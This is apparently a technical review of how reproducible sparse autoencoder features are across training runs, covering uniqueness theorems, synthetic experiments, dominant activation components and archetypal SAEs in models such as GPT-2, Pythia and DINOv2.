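Suppose two runs learn dictionaries $A$ and $A'$ that both satisfy the spark condition. Then there is a set of $k$-sparse codes (lists of coefficients) such that, if both dictionaries rebuild all the resulting activations exactly, each with $k$-sparse codes, then $A' = APD$, where $P$ reorders the directions and $D$ rescales them. The two runs would then have found the same decomposition, up to order and scale. The original theorem is slightly stronger, because it requires only one of the dictionaries to satisfy the spark condition.

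The proof is short for $k = 1$. With one example of each feature, every activation is a multiple of one direction in $A$. The second dictionary may also use only one direction per activation, so it must contain a direction on each of the same lines. No two features share a line, so there are $m$ lines, and the second dictionary's $m$ directions include exactly one on each.

For $k = 2$, activations that combine features 1 and 2 fill a plane, and those that combine features 1 and 3 fill another. With enough examples, the second dictionary must reproduce both planes. The planes intersect in a single line, the direction of feature 1, so these combinations determine that direction even if feature 1 never occurs alone.

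The theorem assumes examples of every combination of $k$ features, so the number of examples grows very quickly. Hillar and Sommer show that $k + 1$ random examples of each combination are enough, with probability 1. For 16 features and $k = 3$, that means 2,240 examples for 560 combinations. The most consistent SAE that Song and colleagues trained on Pythia has 16,384 features and $k = 20$, which gives about $8 \times 10^{65}$ combinations.

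Garfinkle and Hillar relax these requirements by allowing some combinations to be missing, as long as the combinations that contain a given feature have no other feature in common. With six features arranged in a circle, for example, the six neighbouring pairs are enough, instead of all 15.

If only some combinations of features occur, the data can determine even a dictionary that fails the spark condition. Suppose the first five directions are perpendicular and the sixth is $v = e_1 + e_3 + e_5$. Then $e_1 + e_3$ equals $v - e_5$, which violates the condition for $k = 2$. But if features occur only with their neighbours on the circle, the pair $e_1, e_3$ never appears, and the data still determine the dictionary.

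The relaxed theorem also allows small reconstruction errors, and the recovered directions are then wrong by at most a constant times that error. It still requires an enormous number of examples, because the proof has to allow for a second dictionary that spreads the examples from one plane over many combinations of its own directions. In small simulations, a fraction of that number was usually enough.

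### Which premises a researcher can check

Exact sparsity is the easiest premise for an SAE to satisfy, since a TopK SAE never uses more than $k$ features per input, but the network itself may not have that limit. If the network combines 10 features on one input and 60 on another, no single $k$ describes the data.

Reconstruction error is easy to measure, and on real models it is far from zero. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained a TopK SAE with 4,096 features on Pythia-160M activations scaled to length 1. The mean squared error was 0.166, about a sixth of the activations' squared length.

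Checking the spark condition directly is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. Song and colleagues propose a round-trip test instead, which multiplies a $k$-sparse code by the dictionary to get an activation, then checks whether the encoder returns the original code. If this works for every $k$-sparse code, the dictionary must satisfy the spark condition, because the encoder gives one answer per activation and so could not recover two different codes from the same activation. But a researcher can only test a sample of codes, so a successful test is evidence, not proof.

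The requirement for varied examples concerns the hidden features behind the activations, so researchers cannot verify it on a real network. The Pythia SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens, which cannot include $8 \times 10^{65}$ combinations. The relaxed theorem needs far fewer combinations, but nobody knows which ones a language model produces. Song and colleagues therefore treat the high agreement they found on language models as evidence of approximate consistency, not as a consequence of the theorem.

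Even if every premise held, training could still fail. The theorem compares dictionaries that already fit the data perfectly, and Hillar and Sommer leave open when an optimizer will find such a dictionary.

### Recovering a known dictionary

Song and colleagues tested whether SAEs behave as the theorem predicts by generating data from dictionaries they had chosen. Their first test used 16 random directions in 8 dimensions, and three were active in each of 50,000 examples. That is about 89 examples per combination of three directions, well above the four that the random version of the theorem requires. The SAEs also had 16 features. With features matched one-to-one to the true directions, the mean absolute cosine similarity was 0.97 for TopK and 0.63 for a standard ReLU SAE.

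The second score is about what random directions would get. In 8 dimensions, the absolute cosine between two random directions averages 0.29, and the largest of 16 such cosines averages about 0.68. Matching the directions one-to-one lowers the expected score to roughly 0.6. The standard SAE had reached 0.72 earlier in training, so it first found some of the structure and then lost it.

Song and colleagues also found that agreement between runs ended close to agreement with the true dictionary, and concluded that agreement between runs can serve as a proxy for agreement with the true dictionary. The TopK result supports this conclusion, but the standard SAE's result does not, because both of its scores were near chance and would have been similar anyway.

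The test may also have favoured TopK for a reason unrelated to the theorem. The true coefficients were negative half the time, and a ReLU SAE cannot produce negative coefficients. It therefore needed two opposite directions for each of the 16 true features, or 32 in total, but had only 16. The paper's theoretical encoder keeps negative values, and if the TopK SAE in the experiment did the same, it needed only 16 directions.

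Nelson and colleagues ran a larger test with 4,096 true features in 768 dimensions, again with positive and negative coefficients. Ordinary TopK SAEs, which allow only positive coefficients, had an agreement score of 0.61 with each other. Allowing negative coefficients raised the score to 0.94. Chance agreement in 768 dimensions is only about 0.14, so a score of 0.61 reflects real but incomplete agreement.

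In another experiment, Song and colleagues varied $k$ for data with 40 features in 8 dimensions, with eight features active at a time. Recovery was best at the true value, $k = 8$, and fell faster below that value than above it. They recommend choosing a slightly larger $k$ than necessary if the true value is unknown. The uniqueness theorem cannot explain this peak, because $2k = 16$ directions in 8 dimensions are never independent. Almost any eight directions can reconstruct every activation exactly, so low error alone does not show which eight are right.

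### Too many features or too few

In the earlier example with 80 true features and 160 SAE features, the score was 0.95 against the truth but 0.77 between runs. Song and colleagues attribute this gap to selection ambiguity. An SAE with spare capacity learns several near-copies of the same true feature, and different runs learn different copies.

Two runs that both recover the true features well can still agree less with each other than with the truth. If two directions each have a cosine of 0.95 with the true one and their errors are unrelated, their cosine with each other is about $0.95^2 = 0.90$. The score against the truth also uses only the 80 best-matching features, while the score between runs includes all 160. If 80 pairs had a cosine of 0.90, the other 80 would have to average 0.64 to give the between-run average of 0.77.

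Theory offers no help at this size. Garfinkle and Hillar prove that a dictionary with $\bar m$ directions, more than the true number $m$, must still contain at least

$$m - (r - 1)(\bar m - m)$$

of the true directions, where $r$ is the number of combinations in which each feature occurs. For $m = 80$ and $r = 2$, a dictionary of 90 directions must contain at least 70 true ones. For a dictionary of 160, the guaranteed number is zero.

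An SAE that is too small has to leave features out or merge them. With 800 true features and 80 SAE features, the scores fell to 0.75 against the true features and 0.60 between runs. A second experiment with the same numbers of features, in 20 dimensions, gave 0.74 and 0.62. Random directions would score about 0.67 and 0.53 in that experiment, so the SAEs recovered much less than the raw scores suggest.

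Song and colleagues then divided the 800 features into 100 equally common groups and let only features from the same group occur together. Agreement between runs rose from 0.62 to 0.67, but agreement with the true dictionary stayed near 0.74, so runs can become more alike without recovering the true dictionary more accurately.

Real features also differ greatly in how often they occur. To imitate this, the researchers used ten groups of 80 features, with the second group half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. The number of SAE features devoted to a group was roughly proportional to its frequency to the power 1.34. By this rule, the most common group gets about 36 of the 80 SAE features and the rarest gets one or two, a 22-fold difference for a tenfold difference in frequency.

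Training favors common features because errors on them raise the average loss more often. But one or two directions cannot represent 80 rare features, and each run can choose or blend those features differently. The SAE therefore has too few directions for rare features even when it has near-copies of common ones.

How strongly a feature's frequency is linked to its agreement across runs depends on the SAE's capacity. In a model with 400,000 true features, the link was weak for SAEs with 80 or 160 features. For SAEs with 10,000 features, it was strong over a wide range of frequencies.

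### The theoretical case for instability

Nelson and colleagues write that SAEs are highly unstable in both theory and practice. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if two independent runs on unlimited data always give almost the same dictionary and almost the same coefficients for every input, apart from order and sign. This is stricter than comparing dictionaries alone, since two SAEs can have the same directions but activate different ones on the same text.

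They name three obstacles:

- **One-way coefficients.** An SAE that allows only positive coefficients may need separate directions for a concept and its opposite. These lie on the same line, which classical theory does not allow.
- **Overlapping directions.** If directions that occur together are too similar, small errors can change which ones seem to be active.
- **Simple encoders.** An SAE computes its coefficients in one nearly linear step, which may be too crude to find the best sparse code even when the dictionary is right.

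The impossibility theorem addresses the overlap by showing that a dictionary exists for which every encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different features on some inputs. A small version of the construction has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2), before they are scaled to length 1. The activation (3, 3) is three times the first plus three times the second, and also the sum of the last two. Both combinations use two directions and reconstruct the activation exactly.

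This does not contradict the uniqueness theorem, because four directions in a plane violate the spark condition for $k = 2$, and the general construction violates it in the same way. The construction shows that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable coefficients. It does not show that trained SAEs have such dictionaries or that two runs are likely to differ, so the claim of high instability depends more on experiments than on this proof.

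Nelson and colleagues also prove a positive result. It replaces the spark condition with the requirement that

$$(1 - \delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1 + \delta)\|z\|^2$$

for some $\delta < 1$. Here $D$ is the dictionary, and $z$ may use any features that are active on either of two observed inputs. The spark condition only prevents $Dz$ from being zero, while this one keeps it well away from zero. It also ignores combinations that never occur in the data. If reconstruction error is small and the inputs are varied enough, both the dictionary and the coefficients are then nearly unique.

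One of the original assumptions was too weak. The researchers discovered this while translating the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They had required varied examples for each set of active features in one SAE, but the proof depends on varied examples that also activate a common set of features in the other SAE. They now make a stronger assumption about the data that ensures this.

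Current SAEs are far from meeting the conditions of this guarantee. For $k = 40$ and activations of length 1, the theorem requires an error of at most about 0.01 on every input, even with the most favourable values for its other constants. The TopK SAE on Pythia had a typical error of $\sqrt{0.166} \approx 0.41$. Its dictionaries still agreed at 0.81 across seeds, so the theorem cannot explain that agreement.

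### Three different failures

Ghosh and colleagues prove a theorem that separates the question of uniqueness from the question of training. It compares an SAE trained on all the data with one trained on a random fraction of it. As the amount of data grows, the encoder and decoder directions of the two SAEs become identical up to order if four conditions hold:

1. Both runs minimize the same objective on the same kind of data.
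2. The average loss on each sample approaches the true average loss.
3. Training comes ever closer to the lowest possible loss.
4. All solutions with the lowest true loss have the same features.

The proof is brief because the result follows almost directly from the conditions. Both runs approach the best solutions, and those solutions share one set of features, so the runs approach each other. Ghosh and colleagues assume that training succeeds and that the solution is unique, but don't prove either. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence. As they added data, the share of matched features rose from 2% to 29%, which is consistent with eventual agreement but also with levelling off at 50%.

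If the fourth condition fails, there is no unique optimum. Tang and colleagues show that this happens easily when an SAE has more units than there are true features. Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and never occur together, but the SAE has three units and can activate two at a time. It can then reconstruct both features perfectly with the directions (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Half the sum of the first two is (1, 0), and half the sum of the first and third is (0, 1). None of the three matches a true feature, although each has a cosine of 0.71 with at least one, just enough to pass the usual cut-off. Allowing only one active unit would rule out this solution.

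If the third condition fails, training may miss the optimum even if it is unique. This happened to the SAE that got stuck with one mixed unit and one dead unit. Its two true features were perpendicular and $k$ was 1, so only one dictionary could reach zero error, but no small change led to it, and more data would not have helped.

Even when all four conditions hold, the unique dictionary can differ from the directions the network uses. Suppose a network represents "starts with L" as (1, 0) and "lion" as (0, 1). The word "lion" then gives the activation (1, 1), because it also starts with L, and other words that start with L give (1, 0). With two directions and $k = 1$, the only dictionary with zero error contains (1, 0) and (1, 1), so every successful run will find these two and miss the network's own direction for "lion", (0, 1).

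Comparing final losses can help distinguish the first two failures, but not the third. In the lion example, all runs give the same result and the loss is zero. Only an experiment on the network itself, such as removing a direction and observing the output, could reveal the problem.

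## What the unstable features consist of

Two dictionaries can cover exactly the same part of activation space and still share no features under the usual cosine cut-off of 0.7. Suppose one run learns the perpendicular directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a second run learns the rows of

$$\frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

These rows are also perpendicular to each other and have length 1. Each entry of the matrix is the cosine between a row and one of the old directions, so the highest cosine is 2/3, or 0.67. No feature counts as shared, although both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

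Whether training favors one of the two sets depends on the data. The activation (3, 2, 2) has coefficients 3, 2 and 2 in the first set and 8/3, 8/3 and 5/3 in the second. Both sets reconstruct it exactly with three active features, and both lists of coefficients add up to 7, so neither TopK nor an L1 penalty favors either set. The activation (1, 0, 0) favors the first set because it needs only one feature from that set, while the second set would need coefficients of 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3, and most SAEs cannot produce negative coefficients. If the three features often occur alone, the training loss therefore favors the first set. If they almost always occur together at similar strengths, the seed may determine which set training finds.

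Comparing the subspaces found by two runs can reveal agreement that matching individual directions misses. In this case, the second run's directions keep their full length when projected onto the space spanned by the first run's directions. By comparison, three random directions in GPT-2's 768-dimensional space would capture only 0.4% of another direction's squared length.

### Rare features tied to spelling

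Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this kind of hidden agreement in their 96 TopK SAEs for layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and $k = 64$. The average reappearance rate was about 75%, but few features were near that average. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. If every feature had the same 75% chance of reappearing in each run, nearly all the rates would lie between 66% and 84%. With longer training, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

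The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. They also tended to respond to how a word is spelled. A language model described one as detecting "Tro" at the start of words, while a typical stable feature responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

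To measure how much each group matters, the researchers set either $N$ random stable features or $4N$ random unstable ones to zero. Unstable features activate less often, so this removes about 1.6 times as many activations from the unstable group. Even so, removing the unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced its activations.

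Part of this gap may come from activation strength, because the strongest activations belong mostly to stable features and the test matches only the number of activations. The test also averages over all text, so a feature that matters a great deal for one rare word would hardly affect the result.

### A shared region of activation space

Gerasimov and colleagues then asked whether the unstable features of different runs occupy the same region. They first measured the size of the region by its effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions a set of directions uses evenly:

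$$\text{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The singular values $\sigma_k$ measure how far the set extends along each of its main axes. Two equal values give an effective rank of 2, while values of 9 and 1 give 1.38. In sets of equal size, unstable features had an effective rank of roughly 450–500, or 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with roughly 620, or 80–81%, for stable features. Unstable features are therefore more concentrated than stable ones, but they still spread over much of the space.

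The main axes of one run's unstable features captured almost as much of another run's unstable features as the other run's own main axes did. But 450 random axes would capture 59% of any direction's squared length on average, so the overlap is good evidence only where a few axes capture much more than the same number of random axes would.

In a second test, which is easier to interpret, the researchers trained a simple classifier on one run to recognize unstable features from their directions. It worked almost as well on other runs. For features that never reappeared, its F1 score was about 0.73, while labelling every feature unstable would score less than 0.2. F1 is high only if a classifier finds most of the unstable features and raises few false alarms. A feature's direction in activation space therefore helps predict whether it will reappear.

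To show how a shared region could cause instability, the team generated 32-dimensional data from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The features they learned from the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25 and matched the true ones poorly, although the region they spanned was more similar across runs than chance would predict.

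Rotation within the plane cannot fully explain this result. If a run had four evenly spaced directions in the plane, any other direction in the plane would be within 45° of one of them, and their cosine would be at least 0.707, which passes the cut-off. For three quarters of the comparisons to fail, there must be very few learned directions, or they must be close together or point partly out of the plane.

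The SAEs had also missed information in the data. The researchers took activations on which exactly one unstable feature was active, subtracted the SAE's reconstruction, and added that feature's contribution back. If the SAE represents the other features correctly, the remainder is the true feature from the plane. Grouping these remainders into 20 clusters gave directions much closer to the true ones. The instability in this example is therefore at least partly due to the SAE's failure to find the true features, rather than to the existence of several equally good dictionaries. The method required knowing the number of features, so it can't be applied directly to a real network.

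Gerasimov and colleagues present the shared region as one mechanism and do not claim that it accounts for every unstable feature.

### Important features that fail to recur

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the most important features were less stable than random ones in several models, the opposite of what we would expect if stable features carried most of the signal. They trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models and ranked the features by how much the model's prediction error rose when they set each one to zero. In the five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no counterpart in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart.

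The cause is a few extremely large activation values, often on the first token of a text. Later tokens attend to them, and they are part of how the model works. Because of them, 70–99.9% of the variance in these layers lies along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1).

Suppose the PC1 part of an activation is $xv$, where $v$ has length 1. One feature aligned with $v$ can rebuild it with a coefficient of $x$. Two features at 60° to $v$, on opposite sides, can do the same:

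$$d_\pm = \tfrac{1}{2}v \pm \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}u, \qquad x\,d_+ + x\,d_- = xv$$

Here $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $v$. The parts of the two features along $u$ cancel. Another run could use a different direction perpendicular to $v$, and if that direction is also perpendicular to $u$, that run's two features have a cosine of only 0.25 with the first run's.

TopK limits only the number of active features, and the two solutions, with one and two active features, are both well under the limit of 64. Both have zero error, so the objective has the same value for both. An L1 penalty would be lower for the single feature ($x$) than for the pair ($2x$).

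The cancellation also explains why such features look so important. Removing one of the pair leaves the other's sideways part, and the squared error is $x^2$, the same as from removing both. For a pair at 80° to $v$, removing one feature causes an error of $8.3x^2$, while removing both still causes an error of $x^2$. Delisle and Tan confirmed this by removing only the sideways part of each top-50 feature in four models, which left PC1 intact but still caused 88–100% of the damage.

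Real SAEs spread PC1 over more than two features. Each model had 38 to 106 features partly aligned with PC1, about 1% of its live features. At most 2.6% of these partly aligned features were shared between runs. Some runs also had a feature that pointed almost exactly along PC1, and these features reappeared every time.

Adding an L1 penalty to the TopK objective on GPT-2 raised the shared fraction of the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the number of active features and the error outside PC1 changed by less than 1%. The number of partly aligned features rose from 65 to 1,307 per run, whereas the example would suggest that a single aligned feature replaces them. They still made up 73% of the top 50, but separate runs now learned similar ones, with 72% shared instead of 3%. The difference between a penalty of $2x$ and one of $x$ is a good reason for the L1 term to matter, but it does not fully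 explain how the term produces agreement between runs.

Delisle and Tan tested this more directly by subtracting PC1 from the activations before training and adding it back to the SAE's output. In the seven models whose top features had been less reproducible than average, the shared fraction of the top 50 features rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance, 96% of the top 50 were already shared without this step.

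Across whole dictionaries, the shared fraction stayed between 44% and 68%. PC1 therefore accounts for the instability of the highest-ranked features but not most of the other unshared features.

The way importance is measured also contributes to the instability. In GPT-2, leaving the first token of each text out of the ranking raised the shared fraction of the top 50 features from 5.5% to 70%, with the same dictionaries. Replacing a feature's activations with other nonzero values it often takes, instead of zero, raised the shared fraction to 83%. The same replacement gave only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B, so a better measure does not solve the problem in every model.

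PC1 is a real part of the network's activity, but the individual features that divide it up are artifacts of the run. An editing experiment by Delisle and Tan supports this reading. They tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by changing five features chosen from the top 50. They never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After they excluded the partly aligned features from the ranking, they succeeded in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, respectively. In Gemma 2 2B, whose top features were already stable, the success rate was about 65% with or without the exclusion.

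A dominant component also makes it harder to compare runs by their final loss. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1. Two runs could have almost identical losses even if one were much worse at reconstructing the variance outside PC1.

These experiments favour Paulo and Belrose's side of the dispute over TopK and ReLU SAEs. Delisle and Tan compared the two types in eight models, with about 60 active features per SAE. In every model, ReLU SAEs shared more of their live features than TopK SAEs did, for example 75% against 47% in GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues also found ReLU SAEs more stable at similar sparsity, but their reconstructions were less accurate, explaining 83% of the variance compared with 89% for TopK.

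### Why both findings about importance can be true

The masking test drew features at random from the stable and unstable groups, while Delisle and Tan looked at the extreme top of a ranking. The reversal they found is confined to that top. Across all live features, importance and reproducibility had a weak positive correlation, between 0.11 and 0.19. These are the shared fractions for GPT-2:

| Features | Shared with another run |
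|---|---|
| Top 50 by importance | 5.5% |
| Top 150 | 45.8% |
| Top 300 | 60.1% |
| Whole dictionary | 46.6% |

Most of the important features are therefore more reproducible than average, but a few dozen unstable features that rebuild PC1 rank above them in importance. A random sample of unstable features contains few of these, so its effect can be small even when some unstable features have very large effects.

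Text length may also matter. Delisle and Tan cut their texts off at 128 tokens, so a relatively large share of their tokens were first tokens. In longer texts, removing these features would probably do less damage on average.

This problem particularly affects researchers who study only the top 50 features of a single SAE. They can check each feature's cosine with PC1 without a second run. When Delisle and Tan removed features with a squared cosine of at least 0.01 from the ranking, the filter excluded less than 4% of the live features in every model, and at least 77.5% of the new top 50 were shared.

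### Concepts that need several directions

Some concepts do not fit along a single direction. In the language model Mistral-7B, the activations for the twelve months form a ring in calendar order. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) show in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* that moving an activation around the ring changes which month the model predicts. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found similar shapes for days, ages, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. They call these curved, low-dimensional shapes concept manifolds.

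An SAE can represent a ring with a few directions that are active together or with many that are active one at a time. If two features can be active at once, three directions 120° apart are enough, because every point on the ring lies between two of them. If only one can be active, the worst error with $n$ evenly spaced directions on a ring of radius 1 is $\sin(180°/n)$. Keeping it below 0.1 takes 32 directions, and below 0.05 takes 63.

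Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version. For a concept that varies freely in $d$ dimensions, the number of directions needed grows at least in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $t$ is the concept's distance from the origin, $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, and $k$ is the number of directions active at once, with $k < d$. For three dimensions and one active direction, halving the error takes about four times as many directions. In one SAE for Mistral-7B, the months were divided mainly among 12 features.

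An L1 penalty can encourage such splitting even when a few directions would be enough. The penalty for the point (0.6, 0.8) is 1.4 if the SAE builds it from the two axes, but only 1 if the SAE has a direction pointing straight at it. Dalili and Mahdavi show that adding a direction within the concept's space can lower the L1 loss even when the existing directions already span that space, though their result does not cover TopK. So although the L1 penalty discourages cancelling pairs, it can increase the number of features the SAE learns for a ring.

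Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, observed this in ReLU SAEs trained on points from a circle. SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features divided the circle into smaller and smaller arcs, and each increase lowered the loss slightly. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped dividing the shape, and extra features soon brought no benefit. It is still unknown which of the two cases resembles real networks.

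If dividing a common concept among more features keeps lowering the loss, those features are unavailable for anything else, including rare concepts. In one simulation, a dictionary with 100 million features represented only 3 million distinct concepts.

Bhalla and colleagues tested five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, and all of them represented the shapes with many overlapping features rather than a minimal set of directions. For calendar years, some features responded to the last digit, so they were active for one year in every ten, while others responded to the decade.

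They argue that this helps explain instability. Rotating a set of evenly spaced directions around a ring gives another set that works equally well, so different seeds can produce different sets. This is plausible, but they did not compare runs with different seeds.

A flat ring is also too simple to cause many failed matches. As in the plane with 20 features, every direction lies within 45° of one of any four evenly spaced directions, so the rotated sets would still match at 0.7. The explanation works better for shapes with three or more dimensions, such as the one colours form by varying in hue and lightness. The rotation at the start shows that three dimensions are enough for every match to fail.

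In such a case, the concept is real, but how it is split into features depends on the run. Researchers would have to compare groups of features instead of individual ones, and direction alone may not identify the groups. Bhalla and colleagues found that patterns of joint activity showed which features belonged to the same concept, but cosines between decoder directions did not.

### Predicting stability from one run

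Training many SAEs to find the stable features takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict stability from a single run. They trained three TopK SAEs on the small language model Pythia-70M, each with 8,192 features and $k = 64$. They called a feature stable if it had a counterpart in both other runs and unstable if it had one in neither. They excluded features with a counterpart in only one.

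Their classifier used six measurements of each feature:

- how often it is active
- how strongly it is active on average
- how much the reconstruction error rises without it
- the length of its encoder direction
- its encoder bias, which affects how easily it becomes active
- how crowded its surroundings are, measured as its average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary

The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.869, meaning it scored a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one 86.9% of the time. Activity frequency alone reached 0.610, and crowding alone reached 0.816.

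Crowded features reappeared more often than isolated ones, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite. An isolated direction had seemed like something every run would have to find, while a crowded region had seemed to leave room for the kind of rotation described above.

Matched features are very likely the same feature, even in crowded regions, where a feature might have more chances to match a nearby direction by accident. When the researchers randomly rotated the other dictionary, which keeps its crowded regions but destroys any real correspondence, crowding predicted matches no better than chance. They also compared when matched features were active. The median correlation was 0.90 for the best match and no more than 0.03 for the second best. Agreement was even higher in the most crowded tenth of features, at 0.95.

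This is compatible with the lower effective rank of the unstable features in GPT-2, because features can share a region and still be isolated within it. About 1,600 features were unstable, and that many random directions in 450 dimensions would typically have a highest cosine of only about 0.18 with one another. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions may represent important concepts to which every run devotes many features, while isolated features may be left over from the random initialization.

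Comparing a feature with only two other runs is not enough to call it unstable, but the prediction was slightly better in a check with five runs. The classifier worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2, it first scored 0.414, worse than chance, because the measurements it uses have a very different range there. Rescaling them raised the score to 0.772.

Two conditions may have made the task easier or changed the result. All runs used the data in the same order, and the researchers kept the first token of each text. In GPT-2, that token's activation vector is 34 times as long as the median, so some unstable features may be fragments of PC1.

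### Stable artifacts and unstable real features

Some artifacts would appear in every run. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes SAE features that are active on a large share of tokens and come in pairs pointing in nearly opposite directions. Their number stabilized early in training, so they are unlikely to be random noise.

Dorrell traces the pairs to the ban on negative coefficients, which forces an SAE to use a separate feature for each half of an axis. This also explains why none of these features is active on more than half of the inputs. The pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative coefficients. The axis is real, but the SAE splits it into two features. Comparing seeds would not reveal that the split comes from the SAE, because the ban applies to every run.

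The reverse also happens. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied SAE features from a model that predicts protein structure. Four features responded to zinc-binding sites in proteins, and a fifth responded to a short sequence found in the active part of certain enzymes. Jedryszek and Crook checked these features against a database of known proteins. The enzyme feature was active on nine of the 23 such sequences in the data and, in proteins that contained one, was active nowhere else.

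Yet none of the five features was stable. Their average cosine similarities with their best matches in two other runs ranged from 0.21 to 0.41, so a filter that kept only features above 0.5 would have discarded all five. The shared-region explanation did not fit them either. The five averaged 0.13 on a measure of how well groups of features span the same subspace in different runs, while features for single amino acids averaged 0.36.

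Five features are a small sample, and the SAEs allowed unusually many active features, 256 for activations with only 384 dimensions. When Lim and colleagues used $k = 256$ on activations with 512 dimensions, only 16% of the live features were stable, compared with about 64% at $k = 64$. The zinc features might therefore reappear in sparser SAEs. The database check also shows only that the features track real biology. Testing whether the protein model uses them would require changing the features and observing its predictions.

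## Methods that raise agreement, and agreement that misleads

If two dictionaries differ because many solutions fit the data about equally well, restricting the possible solutions should make the dictionaries more similar. Subtracting the dominant component before training and adding an L1 penalty both increased agreement on the most important features of GPT-2. Other remedies restrict the directions, coefficients or weights of an SAE, or combine several runs. Some of these greatly reduce reconstruction accuracy. An agreement score can also rise for reasons unrelated to the network.

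### Directions built from real activations

An ordinary SAE can place its directions anywhere in activation space. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, allow only weighted averages of real activations. The idea comes from archetypal analysis, a statistical method that Cutler and Breiman introduced in 1994. The dictionary is

$$D = WC, \qquad W_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j W_{ij} = 1$$

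Each row of $C$ is an activation vector, each row of $W$ holds the weights of one average, and each row of $D$ is a direction. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the data, the smallest region without dents that contains every point.

The constraint rules out some false solutions. In the earlier example with three units, an SAE rebuilt the true features (1, 0) and (0, 1) from the false directions (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). All the data lie on the positive halves of the two axes. No average of such points has a negative coordinate, so an archetypal SAE could not learn (1, −1) or (−1, 1), though it could still learn the mixture (½, ½).

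The vision model DINOv2 produced more than 250 million activations, too many to weight individually, so Fel and colleagues used k-means to group them into 32,000 clusters. The cluster averages, called centroids, became the rows of $C$. The hull of these centroids excludes the outermost data points, so a relaxed version of the method lets each direction move a short distance outside it.

On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE had a mean matched cosine of 0.927 between runs, compared with 0.542 for a TopK SAE. It explained 89.3% of the variance, almost as much as the 89.5% for TopK. Convex NMF, an older method that also builds its directions from averages of the data, was about as stable at 0.933 but explained only 55%. The archetypal SAE therefore seemed to be as stable as the older methods with almost no loss in explained variance compared with TopK.

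### The dispute over the shared start

In Fel and colleagues' published code, $W$ starts as an identity matrix, so each direction starts as a single centroid. Runs that use the same centroids therefore start with identical dictionaries, while the ordinary SAEs in the comparison started with different random dictionaries.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, trace the high agreement to this shared start. They distinguish stability, or agreement at the end of training, from stabilization, in which runs with different starts move closer together. Stabilization is evidence that the data favour one solution, but stability alone is not, because runs can also agree by staying close to a shared starting point.

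To separate the effect of initialization from that of the constraint, Brzozowski and Chung initialized the dictionary of an ordinary TopK SAE with the same centroids. They used DINOv2 activations for images of rabbits (the example in the original public notebook) and activations from Pythia-160M. The distance in the table is one minus the mean matched cosine, so lower values mean closer agreement.

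| | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: variance explained | Pythia: distance | Pythia: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal SAE, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| Ordinary SAE, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

On DINOv2, the shared start alone reduced the distance from 0.433 to 0.068, and adding the constraint raised it to 0.243. On Pythia, the constraint also removed a large part of the explained variance. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly could not get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on text.

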